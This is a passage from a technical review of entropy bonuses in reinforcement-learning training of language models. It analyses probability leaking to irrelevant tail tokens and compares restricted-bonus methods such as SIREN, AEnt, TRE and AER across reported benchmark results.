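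Other evidence concerns mistakes more than entropy. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models carry out long series of simple steps. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), earlier errors in the context caused further errors in Qwen3 models of every size from 4 to 32 billion parameters, but the effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Hiding the older turns also helped. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that models lost a limited amount of quality when continuing their own text, and that the loss didn't grow with the length of that text.

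For Qwen3 4B, *EAGer* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.55 between the highest entropy during a solution and the pass rate. This is weak support for a cascade, because a hard problem can cause both high entropy and failure. The entropy measure also used only 20 tokens per position, which leaves out almost the whole tail.

The rise in entropy as base models generate text is well established, and in some tasks errors clearly lead to more errors. One irrelevant token could plausibly start this process, but that is unproven.

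### Response length in training

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of length by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO under different limits on response length. They used MATH, a set of competition problems, and Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. They set the entropy coefficient to 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01.

On MATH, the two smaller coefficients improved accuracy with a 512-token limit. At 4,096 tokens and above, all three coefficients gave worse results than no bonus. On Countdown, the smallest coefficient helped at a limit of 32 tokens but not at 512. The largest lowered the score by 30.0 percentage points at 32 tokens and by 64.1 points at 512.

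This pattern fits the survival formula, but the design can't separate a growing number of stray tokens from other effects of a longer limit. Actual responses may be much shorter than the limit. A longer limit also lets the model finish more solutions, so accuracy without the bonus rose with the limit, leaving more accuracy for the bonus to reduce. The experiment also didn't measure tail mass.

Without a bonus, the model reached 64.12% on Countdown at 512 tokens, so a loss of 64.1 points means an accuracy of almost zero. If the run at 32 tokens also ended near zero, the larger loss at 512 would reflect only the higher baseline. The collapse is still real, since the model ended below the 2.5% it scored before any training.

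The effect may also depend on model size. With a bonus coefficient of 0.001, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 0.14 points on MATH at a limit of 8,192 tokens and 0.22 points on Countdown at 512. These gains are too small to show that the bonus helped, but they don't fit the claim that long responses make even a mild bonus harmful.

### Numerical errors on rare tokens

Stray tokens also cause problems in the training software. A fast inference engine usually samples the rollouts, and separate, more precise code computes the updates. Both use the same parameters, but they add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so their probabilities differ slightly.

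Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, model this difference as a small error on each logit, of size at most $\delta$. For a token with probability $p$, the two log-probabilities then differ by at most about

$$2\delta(1-p)$$

An error on the token's own logit changes its log-probability by $1-p$ times that error. Errors on the other logits are weighted by those tokens' probabilities, which also add up to $1-p$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the probability of a token at 99% can be off by 0.02% of its value, while that of a tail token can be off by 2%. These figures are worst cases, and most errors will be smaller.

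Sampling favors tokens whose logits the engine happens to overestimate, so the tail tokens in a rollout tend to have higher probabilities in the engine than in the training code. If the logit errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and one token dominates the position, the typical overestimate is about $2\sigma^2$ in log-probability, according to Li and colleagues' formula.

These overestimates add up. If $\sigma = 0.1$, a value chosen only for illustration, each tail token contributes 0.02. A response of 16,000 tokens with a 1% leak contains about 160 tail tokens, and the engine would give the whole response about 25 times the probability that the training code does. With a 0.1% leak, the factor is only 1.4. Because the engine produces such responses too often, they have too much influence on the update. The policy-gradient step on a sampled token's own logit also contains the factor $1-p$,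 which is largest for low-probability tokens, whose probabilities are the least reliable.

When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics with responses of up to 16,384 tokens, the two sets of probabilities soon diverged and training collapsed. Removing only the extreme tail, tokens with less than about two millionths of the top token's probability, kept training stable. This supports their diagnosis, although it comes from one model. They mention no entropy bonus, so tail tokens can cause this problem without one, but a bonus that enlarged the tail would presumably make it worse.

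### Test settings that hide a leak

Researchers began cutting off the tail long before they trained language models this way. Angela Fan and colleagues introduced top-k sampling for story generation in 2018. In 2019, Ari Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, now set as top-p, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Both methods make long texts more coherent but somewhat less varied, and people still commonly use them when running or testing a model.

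Reinforcement learning often samples from the tail tokens that truncated sampling would exclude, because the policy-gradient formula assumes samples from the policy itself. Huang and colleagues drew their rollouts at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary, as did Shen. Both truncated the vocabulary for their tests. Huang and colleagues set top-p to 0.7, and Shen used a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and only the 20 most likely tokens.

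These settings can eliminate a large leak. At a position with one sensible token and a 4.3% leak, that token's probability exceeds 70%, so top-p sampling at 0.7 always selects it. Even without the two cutoffs, Shen's temperature would shrink the same leak to about 0.0002%, and 99% of 4,096-token responses would then contain no tail token. During training, with the leak at 4.3%, only about 1% of responses would have no tail token in their first 100 tokens. A model can therefore do well on a test while nearly all its training rollouts contain irrelevant tokens.

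The protection fails abruptly once the leak passes the cutoff, which is 30% when top-p is 0.7. At a uniform leak of 31%, tail tokens would receive 1.4% of the draws, and only about a quarter of responses would reach 100 tokens without a tail token. Roush and colleagues found that, at one point in a story by Llama-3.1-8B, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 enlarged the nucleus from 4 tokens to 51,845 with top-p at 0.9.

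The length experiment used top-p 0.7 at test time. That cutoff would have removed a leak of a few percent, so a leak that small can't explain the near-zero accuracy on Countdown. Either the leak had grown to around 30% or more at many positions, or training on bad rollouts had made the model rank wrong tokens first. Testing the same model with and without the cutoff would help distinguish these explanations.

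## What training runs with an entropy bonus show

Researchers have trained language models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with and without an entropy bonus, mostly on mathematics problems. Some runs with the bonus broke down completely, many scored about the same as runs without it, and a few did better. Most groups measured only accuracy and total entropy, so there is more evidence that training went wrong than that probability went to irrelevant tokens.

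### An entropy explosion by step 40

Jiang and colleagues tested two entropy bonus coefficients on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a limit of 3,072 tokens per response and all other settings the same. With a coefficient of 0.001, entropy fell early in training, much as it did without a bonus, and the model could solve a smaller share of validation problems in 16 attempts as training went on. With 0.005, entropy exploded by step 40 of a planned 714, when the model had trained on about 5,000 problems.

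The group compared this checkpoint with the original model on a question from AIME 2024. For the first token of its response, the original model put nearly all the probability on a few meaningful tokens. After training, the distribution was nearly uniform, and the text that followed was largely meaningless. Entropy was high at almost every position.

This is the most direct observation of a leak in any of these studies. The first token is useful to examine because no earlier stray token can have affected the model's prediction. But the detailed evidence comes from one question and a few further examples from AIME 2025, all at a single checkpoint after the explosion. Based on the gradient, a bonus should first move probability to plausible alternatives and only later to the tail, but one late checkpoint can't confirm that order.

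*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* plots another run in which an entropy bonus drove entropy to its upper bound. Total entropy is enough here to show that probability leaked into the tail, because only a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary reaches the bound. Jin and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.37 nats before training, about a thirtieth of the maximum for a vocabulary of 150,000.

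An entropy bonus can apparently destabilise training even when its formula leaves out most of the tail, which complicates the explanation. Jiang and colleagues removed one component of SIREN, their proposed repair, leaving a bonus that counted only likely tokens at high-entropy positions. Even with a coefficient of 0.0001, entropy rose too high, and average accuracy was 30.6%, compared with 44.5% for the ordinary bonus at 0.001. One possible reason is that the set of likely tokens grows as the distribution flattens, so tokens that start in the tail can later join that set.

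### Irrelevant words in the rollouts

In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report the largest drop in average accuracy over several benchmarks. They trained two larger models using GRPO with an entropy bonus coefficient of 0.002 and responses of up to 8,192 tokens. The bonus lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 57.4% to 50.4% for Qwen3-14B and from 48.6% to 23.3% for Qwen2.5-32B. On AIME 2024, the 32B model scored 3.8% with the bonus and 28.5% without it.

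These are the best scores from each run, and the group stopped runs early when accuracy dropped by more than 10%. The 23.3% is therefore the 32B model's best score before it collapsed. This suggests that the run failed before the model had learned much, so part of the 25-point gap is due to the model not improving.

The group also tracked five words that it considered irrelevant to mathematical reasoning ("cost", "fine", "balanced", "ere" and "trans"), recording the probability of each one whenever the model sampled it. With the bonus, the model sampled nearly all of these words at low probabilities much more often than with plain GRPO.

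Five other words, including "wait" and "perhaps", often begin a new line of reasoning. Plain GRPO had nearly eliminated their low-probability uses, so "wait" appeared mainly where the model was already confident. The bonus increased the noise but did little to restore these rare, useful tokens, which are the main reason for having a bonus. The evidence covers only ten words that the researchers picked themselves, and "cost" or "balanced" can be sensible in some problems. Still, the pattern held for nearly all of the words.

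At step 256 of the 14B run with the bonus, the model sampled some "wait" tokens at positions with an entropy above 10 nats, where 10 nats is the entropy of an even choice among about 22,000 tokens. Real alternatives can't account for that much entropy. By the head and tail decomposition, even with ten sensible tokens sharing probability evenly, all the other tokens together must have held at least 74%. However, the plot covers only positions where the model sampled one of the five reasoning words, so it doesn't show how common such high-entropy positions were.

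### Runs where the bonus made little difference

Shen used the same coefficient of 0.002 on smaller models and saw no such losses. The table compares average accuracy with and without the bonus. The rows for Huang, Lu and colleagues, who call their fix TRE, give accuracy on MATH alone. Each group used its own benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Model | Coefficient | Length limit (tokens) | Without bonus | With bonus |
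|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.001 | 3,072 | 36.3% | 35.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.001 | 3,072 | 44.2% | 44.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 2,048 | 7.3% | 6.6% |
| Huang, Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.001 | 8,192 | 57.0% | 56.6% |
| Huang, Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.001 | 8,192 | 73.5% | 73.7% |
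| Shen | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.002 | 3,072 | 45.0% | 45.2% |
| Shen | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.002 | 3,072 | 51.4% | 51.5% |
| Huang, Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 0.002 | 8,192 | 57.4% | 50.4% |
| Huang, Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.002 | 8,192 | 48.6% | 23.3% |

In a third setting, with a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model of 1.5 billion parameters, Shen's average rose by 0.9 points. Over all three settings, the bonus improved 12 of 18 benchmark scores. It lowered the AIME 2024 score every time, but only by three or four correct answers out of 120 attempts. With the bonus, the two 1.5B models reached plain GRPO's best score in 14% and 9% fewer GPU hours. These results are modest evidence that an entropy bonus can work as intended in a language model, at least early in training.

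Huang, Lu and colleagues trained with PPO and found that the entropy bonus changed scores on MATH and Countdown by less than one point. On a third task, where a reward model rates how helpful chat responses are, the bonus lowered the average rating from 3.24 to 3.19 for the smaller model and from 2.88 to 2.87 for the larger. Fu, Lin and colleagues used the same coefficient, 0.001, and saw a similarly small change, a gain of 0.3 points at both model sizes.

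In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run by Jiang and colleagues, the average score was stable, but the bonus raised AIME 2024 accuracy by 6.5 points and lowered the other four scores by 0.8 to 2.2 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so that gain is equivalent to about two problems. The 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 77.3% to 70.8%, which is harder to dismiss as noise because MATH500 has 500 problems.

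Cui and colleagues (2025) had already varied the coefficient in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. According to Shen, validation accuracy stayed the same across coefficients. Jiang and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that small coefficients bring minimal gains and large ones cause a rapid entropy explosion. Huang, Lu and colleagues chose 0.001 partly because they read those results as showing that this value works best. None of these accounts describes a setting that gave a clear improvement.

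Cui and colleagues also offer a possible explanation for the weak effect of small coefficients that doesn't involve the tail. As Yang and colleagues summarise it, most of the change in entropy comes from a few tokens where high probability and high advantage strongly coincide. A bonus that treats all tokens alike may therefore do little to slow entropy collapse. The harm from large coefficients could still come from probability leaking into the tail.

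### A better score despite an explosion

Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) report the clearest gain from an entropy bonus in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. With the bonus, average accuracy was 40.8%, compared with 34.9% for plain GRPO, even though entropy stayed high throughout training and finally exploded.

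The 6-point gain over plain GRPO overstates the benefit of the bonus, because plain GRPO made the model worse. The model scored 37.8% before training, and the bonus improved on that by 3 points. Training capped responses at 2,048 tokens, which may have taught the plain GRPO model to stop too soon. On OlympiadBench, where accuracy differed most (29.4% for plain GRPO against 40.1% with the bonus), its responses averaged 1,007 tokens, compared with 2,944 for the bonus model. The bonus may have helped mainly by keeping responses long.

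A second experiment, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, supports this reading. The two methods produced responses of nearly equal length, averaging 980 tokens without the bonus and 946 with it, and the accuracy gain was only about one point.

The entropy explosion is harder to reconcile with the good scores. The rise may have been small, since researchers have no agreed threshold for an explosion, and a model with an average entropy of 1 nat is very different from one near 11.9 nats. The tested checkpoint may also have been saved before entropy peaked. If neither explanation holds, this run is evidence that high token entropy during training doesn't always ruin a model's answers at test time.

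### What might explain the spread

Within a single set-up, the size of the coefficient matters. In Jiang and colleagues' runs, a fivefold increase was enough to go from almost no effect to an explosion. In the response-length experiment by Huang, Lu and colleagues, the largest coefficient did by far the most damage on Countdown. Verma saw a 4-billion-parameter model go from entropy collapse to noise when the coefficient was too high.

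The entropy coefficient explains much less of the difference in results across set-ups. Shen trained with GRPO in the verl library at a coefficient of 0.002, and so did Huang, Xu and colleagues, but the results were harmless in one case and disastrous in the other.

The same entropy coefficient can have a different effect in different variants of GRPO. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation in GRPO's formula is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every advantage. Jiang and colleagues' variant skips this division, which makes their bonus at least twice as strong relative to the reward. Their coefficient of 0.001 is therefore comparable to 0.002 or more in ordinary GRPO. Relative to the reward, the bonus their 7B model tolerated was at least as strong as the one that damaged the 14B and 32B models.

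How the software averages entropy probably matters little. Jiang and colleagues average it within each response first, while Huang, Lu and colleagues average over all tokens in a batch, which gives long responses more weight. If the reward term uses the same averaging, the balance between reward and bonus at each position stays the same. Shen's formula is written as a sum over the response, which would make the bonus much larger. At a coefficient of 0.002, one extra nat at each of 1,000 positions would add 2 points, twice the reward for a correct answer. Shen's mild results suggest that the training code used an average instead.

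Response length is a more plausible factor. The two badly damaged models could write up to 8,192 tokens, whereas the two Shen runs in the table had a limit of 3,072. The length experiment on a 1.5B model also supports this explanation. But Huang, Lu and colleagues also allowed 8,192 tokens in their main MATH runs, and accuracy changed by less than half a point. Their coefficient was half as large, so a long limit and a coefficient of 0.002 may do harm only together. None of these studies varied both on a model larger than 1.5B.

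The effect of model size is just as hard to isolate. The two damaged models are the largest in the table, but they come from different generations of Qwen. Among smaller models, size doesn't predict the outcome. Wang, Xu and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B model scored 20 points lower on MATH500 with an entropy bonus than without one, while the 7B model of Huang, Lu and colleagues did slightly better with one. The 2026 runs by Verma, by Fu, Lin and colleagues and by Huang, Lu and colleagues all used models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, which leaves only two runs as evidence for larger models.

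The number of updates doesn't help explain the difference. Huang, Xu and colleagues updated the model once per batch of rollouts, for at most about 1,000 updates in total. Jiang and colleagues made 16 updates per batch, more than 11,000 in a full run, and their 7B model still tolerated the smaller coefficient.

Test settings may account for many of the mild results. Shen tested at a temperature of 0.6, and so did Jiang and colleagues. That temperature would nearly erase a leak of a few percent, as would the top-p cutoff that Huang, Lu and colleagues used. Checkpoint selection can also hide failures, because the best checkpoint of a run may come from before the entropy became unstable. Shen reports the best checkpoint of each run, as do Jiang and colleagues, who selected it on the same benchmarks they used for the final scores.

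These settings can't explain the large losses. Huang, Xu and colleagues always took the most likely token on three of their five benchmarks, including MATH-500. The 32B model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 60.8% with the bonus and 86.6% without it. A model that always takes the most likely token never draws a random tail token, so the bonus must have changed which tokens ranked first or prevented the model from learning.

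Chance may also play a part, since these tables give single scores without error ranges. The results suggest that a coefficient of 0.001 is usually close to harmless for models of up to 8 billion parameters, 0.005 can ruin training, and 0.002 has unpredictable effects.

### How closely the studies looked at the tail

A fall in accuracy is weak evidence of a leak, because training can break down in the same way without an entropy bonus. Yu and colleagues describe a 7B model trained with Clip-Cov, which blocks certain updates and uses no entropy bonus. Its MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Responses reached the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%.

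Total entropy is better evidence, but only when it is extreme. Entropy near 10 nats implies that a lot of probability has leaked to irrelevant tokens, but entropy of 1 or 2 nats could come from a leak or from a larger number of plausible choices. Shen's entropy curves therefore show that training with the bonus became unstable, but not where the probability went. Huang, Xu and colleagues came closer to showing this by tracking individual irrelevant words, and Jiang and colleagues looked at the whole distribution, but only at very few positions. None of these groups reports how total tail mass changed over a training run.

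Some of these researchers already had most of the data needed to measure the tail's total probability. Huang, Xu and colleagues saved the probabilities of the 64 most likely tokens at each position to compare useful and irrelevant words during plain GRPO training. Subtracting the sum of those probabilities from one gives the total for the rest of the vocabulary. Huang, Lu and colleagues logged the average probability of the most likely token, and one minus that average is an upper limit on the tail's average probability. On MATH, the logged average approached 0.99 under plain PPO, so the tail held at most about 1% on average. They plotted this average for plain PPO and for their own method, but not for the ordinary entropy bonus.

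A direct test would track tail mass and head entropy in matched runs with and without a bonus. Defining the head with the min-p rule works well when little probability leaks into the tail, but it fails when entropy explodes. When the distribution is nearly uniform, every token has at least a tenth of the top token's probability, so the rule counts the whole vocabulary as head and gives a tail mass of zero. Defining the head by the starting model's probabilities would avoid this. Training may legitimately promote some tokens that had low probability in the starting model, and the run without a bonus would show how much of the change in tail mass to expect from that.

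Researchers could measure every checkpoint on the same solutions written by the starting model, so that stray tokens in the context don't affect the result. Measuring the same checkpoints on their own rollouts would show how much more tail mass grows once the text contains stray tokens. If the tail explanation is correct, tail mass on the fixed solutions should start to rise before accuracy falls, and it should account for most of the added entropy. If head entropy accounts for most of the increase, the damage must have another cause.

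## Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens, and other repairs

The most direct repair is to exclude tail tokens from the bonus. SIREN, AEnt and TRE do this by rewarding entropy only among tokens that already have a fairly high probability. Other approaches keep tail tokens out of the rollouts, penalise them, change the entropy formula or use no bonus.

### Entropy within a chosen set

At each position, the training software chooses a set $S$ of plausible tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one and takes the entropy of the result:

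$$q_v = \frac{p_v}{\sum_{u \in S} p_u}, \qquad H_S = -\sum_{v \in S} q_v \ln q_v$$

If $S$ contains exactly the sensible tokens, $H_S$ is the head entropy. When the set stays fixed during the gradient step, the gradient has the same form as for ordinary entropy, but only inside the set:

$$\frac{\partial H_S}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} q_v(-\ln q_v - H_S) & v \in S \\ 0 & v \notin S \end{cases}$$

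The excluded logits get no gradient because rescaling cancels their effect. The tail's total probability could double and $H_S$ would stay the same, so the bonus neither rewards nor penalises tail mass. At a position with one sensible token, the ordinary bonus can only raise entropy by moving probability to the tail, while the restricted bonus is zero and has no effect. The term that points towards the average tail token also disappears from the formula for the gradient on the hidden state.

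The rescaling matters because if the software only left the tail's terms out of the entropy sum, the bonus would still rise whenever a nearly certain token lost probability, wherever that probability went. At a 1% leak, it would rise by about 1 nat per unit of leaked probability, compared with 16.5 for the ordinary bonus.

A restricted bonus doesn't stop the tail from growing, however. In the earlier example, the top token has 90% of the probability, a rival has 9% and the tail has 1%. The restricted bonus lowers the top token's logit and raises the rival's by the same amount. Because the top token is much more probable, the two tokens' combined probability falls slightly and the tail's rises. If each logit is a separate parameter, about 5% of the probability that leaves the top token goes to the tail, compared with 6% under the ordinary bonus. The two bonuses differ more once the top token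 and its rival are equally probable. The restricted bonus then has zero gradient, while the ordinary bonus keeps moving probability from both tokens to the tail.

### SIREN, AEnt and TRE

SIREN, the method of Jiang and colleagues, uses the nucleus as its set. It then keeps only the positions whose restricted entropy is above a chosen quantile for that response, on the grounds that most other positions offer no real choice. The average over the remaining positions is $\bar{H}$. SIREN doesn't maximise this average but holds it near an anchor $H_a$, the value of $\bar{H}$ at the first training step:

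$$J - \beta(\bar{H} - H_a)^2$$

Differentiating the second term gives $2\beta(H_a - \bar{H})\nabla\bar{H}$. The anchor therefore works like an entropy bonus whose coefficient changes during training. With $\beta = 0.005$, the effective coefficient is 0.001 when entropy is 0.1 nats below the anchor and zero at the anchor. When entropy is above the anchor, the coefficient is negative, so the term reduces entropy.

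Shen's AEnt removes a set percentage of the least likely tokens. It also adjusts the coefficient after each training step:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \kappa\max(H_{\text{low}} - H_S,\, 0) - \kappa\max(H_S - H_{\text{high}},\, 0)$$

Here $\kappa$ is a step size. The coefficient rises when restricted entropy is below a lower limit and falls when it is above an upper one. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B the limits were 0.15 and 0.24 nats, and AEnt kept the coefficient between 0.0006 and 0.009.

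TRE, short for Trust Region Entropy, comes from Huang, Lu and colleagues. TRE-K uses the $K$ most likely tokens as its set, and TRE-P uses a nucleus with threshold $P$. In both, the bonus is

$$\alpha\,\frac{\ln V}{\ln |S|}\,H_S$$

or zero if the set has only one token. The fraction gives the restricted entropy the same maximum as full-vocabulary entropy. The main runs used $K = 2$, $P = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.001$.

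The table compares accuracy without a bonus, with an ordinary bonus and with a restricted one. The SIREN and AEnt rows show averages over several mathematics benchmarks. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method and model | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | Restricted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.3% | 35.2% | 37.0% |
| SIREN, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
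| SIREN, Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| AEnt, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| AEnt, distilled DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% |
| AEnt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.4% | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| TRE-P on MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.0% | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| TRE-P on MATH, Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| TRE-P on Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.1% | 63.2% | 67.0% |
| TRE-P on Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4% | 72.6% | 75.3% |

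The restricted bonus scored highest in every row, beating no bonus by 0.7 to 2.9 points. Any one of these ten gains could be due to chance, but all ten being positive probably isn't. SIREN helped more when Jiang and colleagues took the most common answer from several attempts. By that measure the 7B model scored 54.6%, compared with 48.7% without a bonus, which suggests that its correct answers agreed more often than its wrong ones. On the smallest model, AEnt matched plain GRPO's best score after 35 GPU hours instead of 57.

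TRE-P also raised the average rating of chat responses from 3.24 to 3.88 for the smaller model and from 2.88 to 3.03 for the larger. The reward model that graded these responses was also used in training, so the models may have learned to score higher without becoming more helpful. Huang, Lu and colleagues did not examine this possibility.

### When tail tokens get into the set

Restricting the bonus to a set of plausible tokens protects against the tail only while that set excludes tail tokens. If a position has one sensible token, as in the earlier example, and 6% of the probability leaks evenly over 150,000 tail tokens, the sensible token keeps only 94%. A 0.95 nucleus must then include about 25,000 tail tokens to reach its threshold.

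The restricted entropy at that position is zero as long as the leak is below 5%. It is 0.17 nats at a leak of 6% and 0.80 nats at 10%, so the bonus rewards a large leak. At 6%, it pushes probability toward the tail about a fifth as strongly as the ordinary bonus does. As the leak grows, more tail tokens enter the restricted set, which strengthens this push further.

The min-p rule compares each token with the most likely one, so it doesn't have to add tokens to meet a quota. At a 6% leak, each tail token has a probability of 0.00004%. The rule excludes it because that is far below the cutoff, a tenth of the top token's 94%. For a position with one sensible token, the table gives the leak at which evenly spread tail tokens first enter the set.

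| Rule | Leak over 150,000 tokens | Leak over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 5% | 5% |
| Top-p, p = 0.99 | 1% | 1% |
| Min-p, one tenth of the top token | 99.99% | 99% |
| Min-p, 2% of the top token | 99.97% | 95% |
| Min-p, $e^{-13}$ of the top token | 25% | 0.2% |

Min-p is clearly safer than top-p here, unless its threshold is extremely low. Real tails are uneven, so their most likely tokens would enter earlier than in the table.

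The results for TRE-P fit this pattern. On Countdown, the 1.5B model scored 67.0% with $P = 0.99$ and 65.7% with $P = 0.999$, which includes tail tokens once their total probability exceeds 0.1%. A threshold of 0.9 also did worse than 0.99, perhaps because it excluded good alternatives.

TRE-K has a different weakness. With $K = 2$, the set always contains two tokens, so the bonus promotes a second token even where only one makes sense. During training on Countdown, the average probability of the most likely token fell to about 0.67 with TRE-K, while it rose to nearly 0.99 with plain PPO. With TRE-P, it also dipped but soon recovered to about 0.9. Huang, Lu and colleagues attribute TRE-K's instability to the fixed set size.

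SIREN's anchor can limit the damage when tail tokens get into the restricted set. These tokens raise the restricted entropy, and if its average passes the anchor, the entropy term changes sign and pushes the average back down. When Jiang and colleagues removed the anchor, entropy rose too far even at a coefficient of 0.0001, and average accuracy was 30.6%, compared with 46.1% for full SIREN.

On MATH500, this version averaged 59.9% over single attempts, but the most common of eight answers was right 81.8% of the time, so the model could evidently still solve most of the problems. Stray tokens that spoiled some attempts at random would produce this gap, but so could other kinds of instability.

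The growing nucleus probably isn't the full explanation. An ordinary bonus with ten times the coefficient didn't cause an explosion in the same set-up. SIREN averages over fewer positions, which gives each one more weight, but it would have to discard more than 90% of positions to make up the tenfold difference. Nobody has explained why such a small bonus did so much harm.

### Whether excluding the tail explains the gains

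SIREN and AEnt also control the strength of the bonus, and TRE changes it, so their better results don't by themselves show that the tail was the problem. In another run, the closest thing to a direct test, Jiang and colleagues removed only SIREN's top-p mask and kept the coefficient at 0.005. Average accuracy fell from 46.1% to 43.1%.

A run with the anchor but neither mask averaged 43.6%. On the two largest benchmarks, it did about as well as full SIREN, scoring 80.7% against 81.9% on MATH500 and 43.2% against 42.5% on OlympiadBench. Most of the masks' benefit therefore came from the AIME and AMC benchmarks, which have few problems. The anchor alone also raised the score for the most common answer to 52.3%, achieving more than half of SIREN's gain over training without a bonus. Excluding the tail seems to help, but much of SIREN's benefit comes from controlling entropy, which the anchor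 does without the masks.

TRE restricts the entropy bonus to the top $K$ tokens, but its scaling factor also makes the bonus stronger. With $K = 2$ and a vocabulary of 150,000, the factor is 11.9/0.69, or about 17. A coefficient of 0.001 is therefore effectively 0.017 on the entropy of the top two tokens, while the ordinary bonus in the same comparison used 0.001 without scaling. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that larger sets did worse, with Countdown accuracy falling from 66.3% at $K = 2$ to 65.0% at $K = 10$. They attribute this to noise from less likely tokens, but the factor falls from 17 to 5 over the same range, so a weaker bonus could also be the cause.

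Their experiment on response length partly controls for the strength of the bonus. An ordinary bonus with a coefficient of 0.01, closer to TRE-K's effective strength, lowered the Countdown score by 64.1 points, so greater strength alone can't explain TRE's gain. It looks as if the restriction makes a strong bonus tolerable and the strong bonus then helps somewhat. Training TRE without the scaling factor would separate the two effects.

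Huang, Lu and colleagues also tried a bonus on min-entropy, which rewards lowering the top token's probability regardless of which tokens gain it. Accuracy was 56.9% on MATH and 60.8% on Countdown, both below plain PPO. Making the model less confident is evidently not enough to improve accuracy, though this bonus also lacked the scaling factor.

AEnt's gains are the hardest to interpret, because it isn't clear whether its percentage refers to a share of the tokens or of the probability. Shen defines the set as the "top (1−p) percent tokens", which suggests a share of the tokens. The settings for the toy problem also suggest this. AEnt removed 98% to 99.7% of the 100,000 actions, leaving 300 to 2,000, and about 500 actions earned some reward.

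In the language model runs, AEnt removed only 25% or 33%. If those are shares of the vocabulary, removing a third of a 150,000-token vocabulary leaves about 100,000 tokens and lowers the maximum entropy only from 11.9 to 11.5 nats. In the log-normal tail that Tang, Liu and colleagues measured in LLaMA3, the least likely third of the tokens holds about 1% of the tail's probability. AEnt would then be close to a full-vocabulary bonus with an adjustable coefficient.

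The adjustable coefficient doesn't obviously explain the gains either. Shen compared it with a constant coefficient, using the reduced token set for both, and the test scores were similar. The adjustable coefficient mainly kept entropy stable and responses shorter. So either removing the least likely tokens matters more than this arithmetic suggests, the percentage refers to probability after all, or some of the difference is chance.

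A full-vocabulary bonus can also do well if a controller limits it. Jin and colleagues describe an earlier version that switches the bonus on only when entropy falls below a threshold. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, developed this into AER, which gives each problem its own coefficient:

$$\lambda(x) = \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\; \rho - g(x))}{\rho}$$

where $g(x)$ is the share of correct rollouts for problem $x$ and $\rho$ is a chosen cutoff. Problems above the cutoff get no bonus, and those with no correct rollouts get the largest. AER sets a target equal to a fixed fraction of the model's initial entropy. It raises $\alpha$ when entropy is below the target and lowers it when entropy is above.

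Compared with GRPO, AER raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 43.9% to 51.1% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 46.0% to 55.4% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The share of problems solved in 32 attempts also rose, by 8.5 and 10 points respectively. These gains are larger than those of any restricted bonus in the table above, although the models and benchmarks differ. The main comparison doesn't include a bonus with a fixed coefficient, so the controller's contribution is unclear.

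This is good evidence that training can benefit from a full-vocabulary bonus. It doesn't refute the tail argument, because limiting entropy also limits leakage. Average entropy is at least the tail mass times the tail entropy, so an average of 0.2 nats allows an average leak of at most 1.7% into a uniform tail. A leak that large would still ruin most long responses, but the controller stops it from growing without limit.

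AER counts against one part of the argument, because it gives its largest bonus to problems that the model never solves, where the reward can't correct a leak. In a preliminary experiment, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues found that a larger coefficient helped when they trained on hard AIME and AMC problems and hurt when they trained on easier GSM8K problems. Accuracy suddenly dropped on both only at a coefficient of 0.1. On hard problems, the benefit of exploration may outweigh the harm from the leak, as long as something limits total entropy.

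### Protecting useful rare tokens

The main objection to cutting off the tail is that some rare tokens are useful. If the top token has 97% probability and "wait" has 0.5%, a 0.95 nucleus excludes "wait", so the bonus does not help preserve it. The model can still sample the word, and the reward can still reinforce it, but GRPO tends to eliminate such words before that happens often enough.

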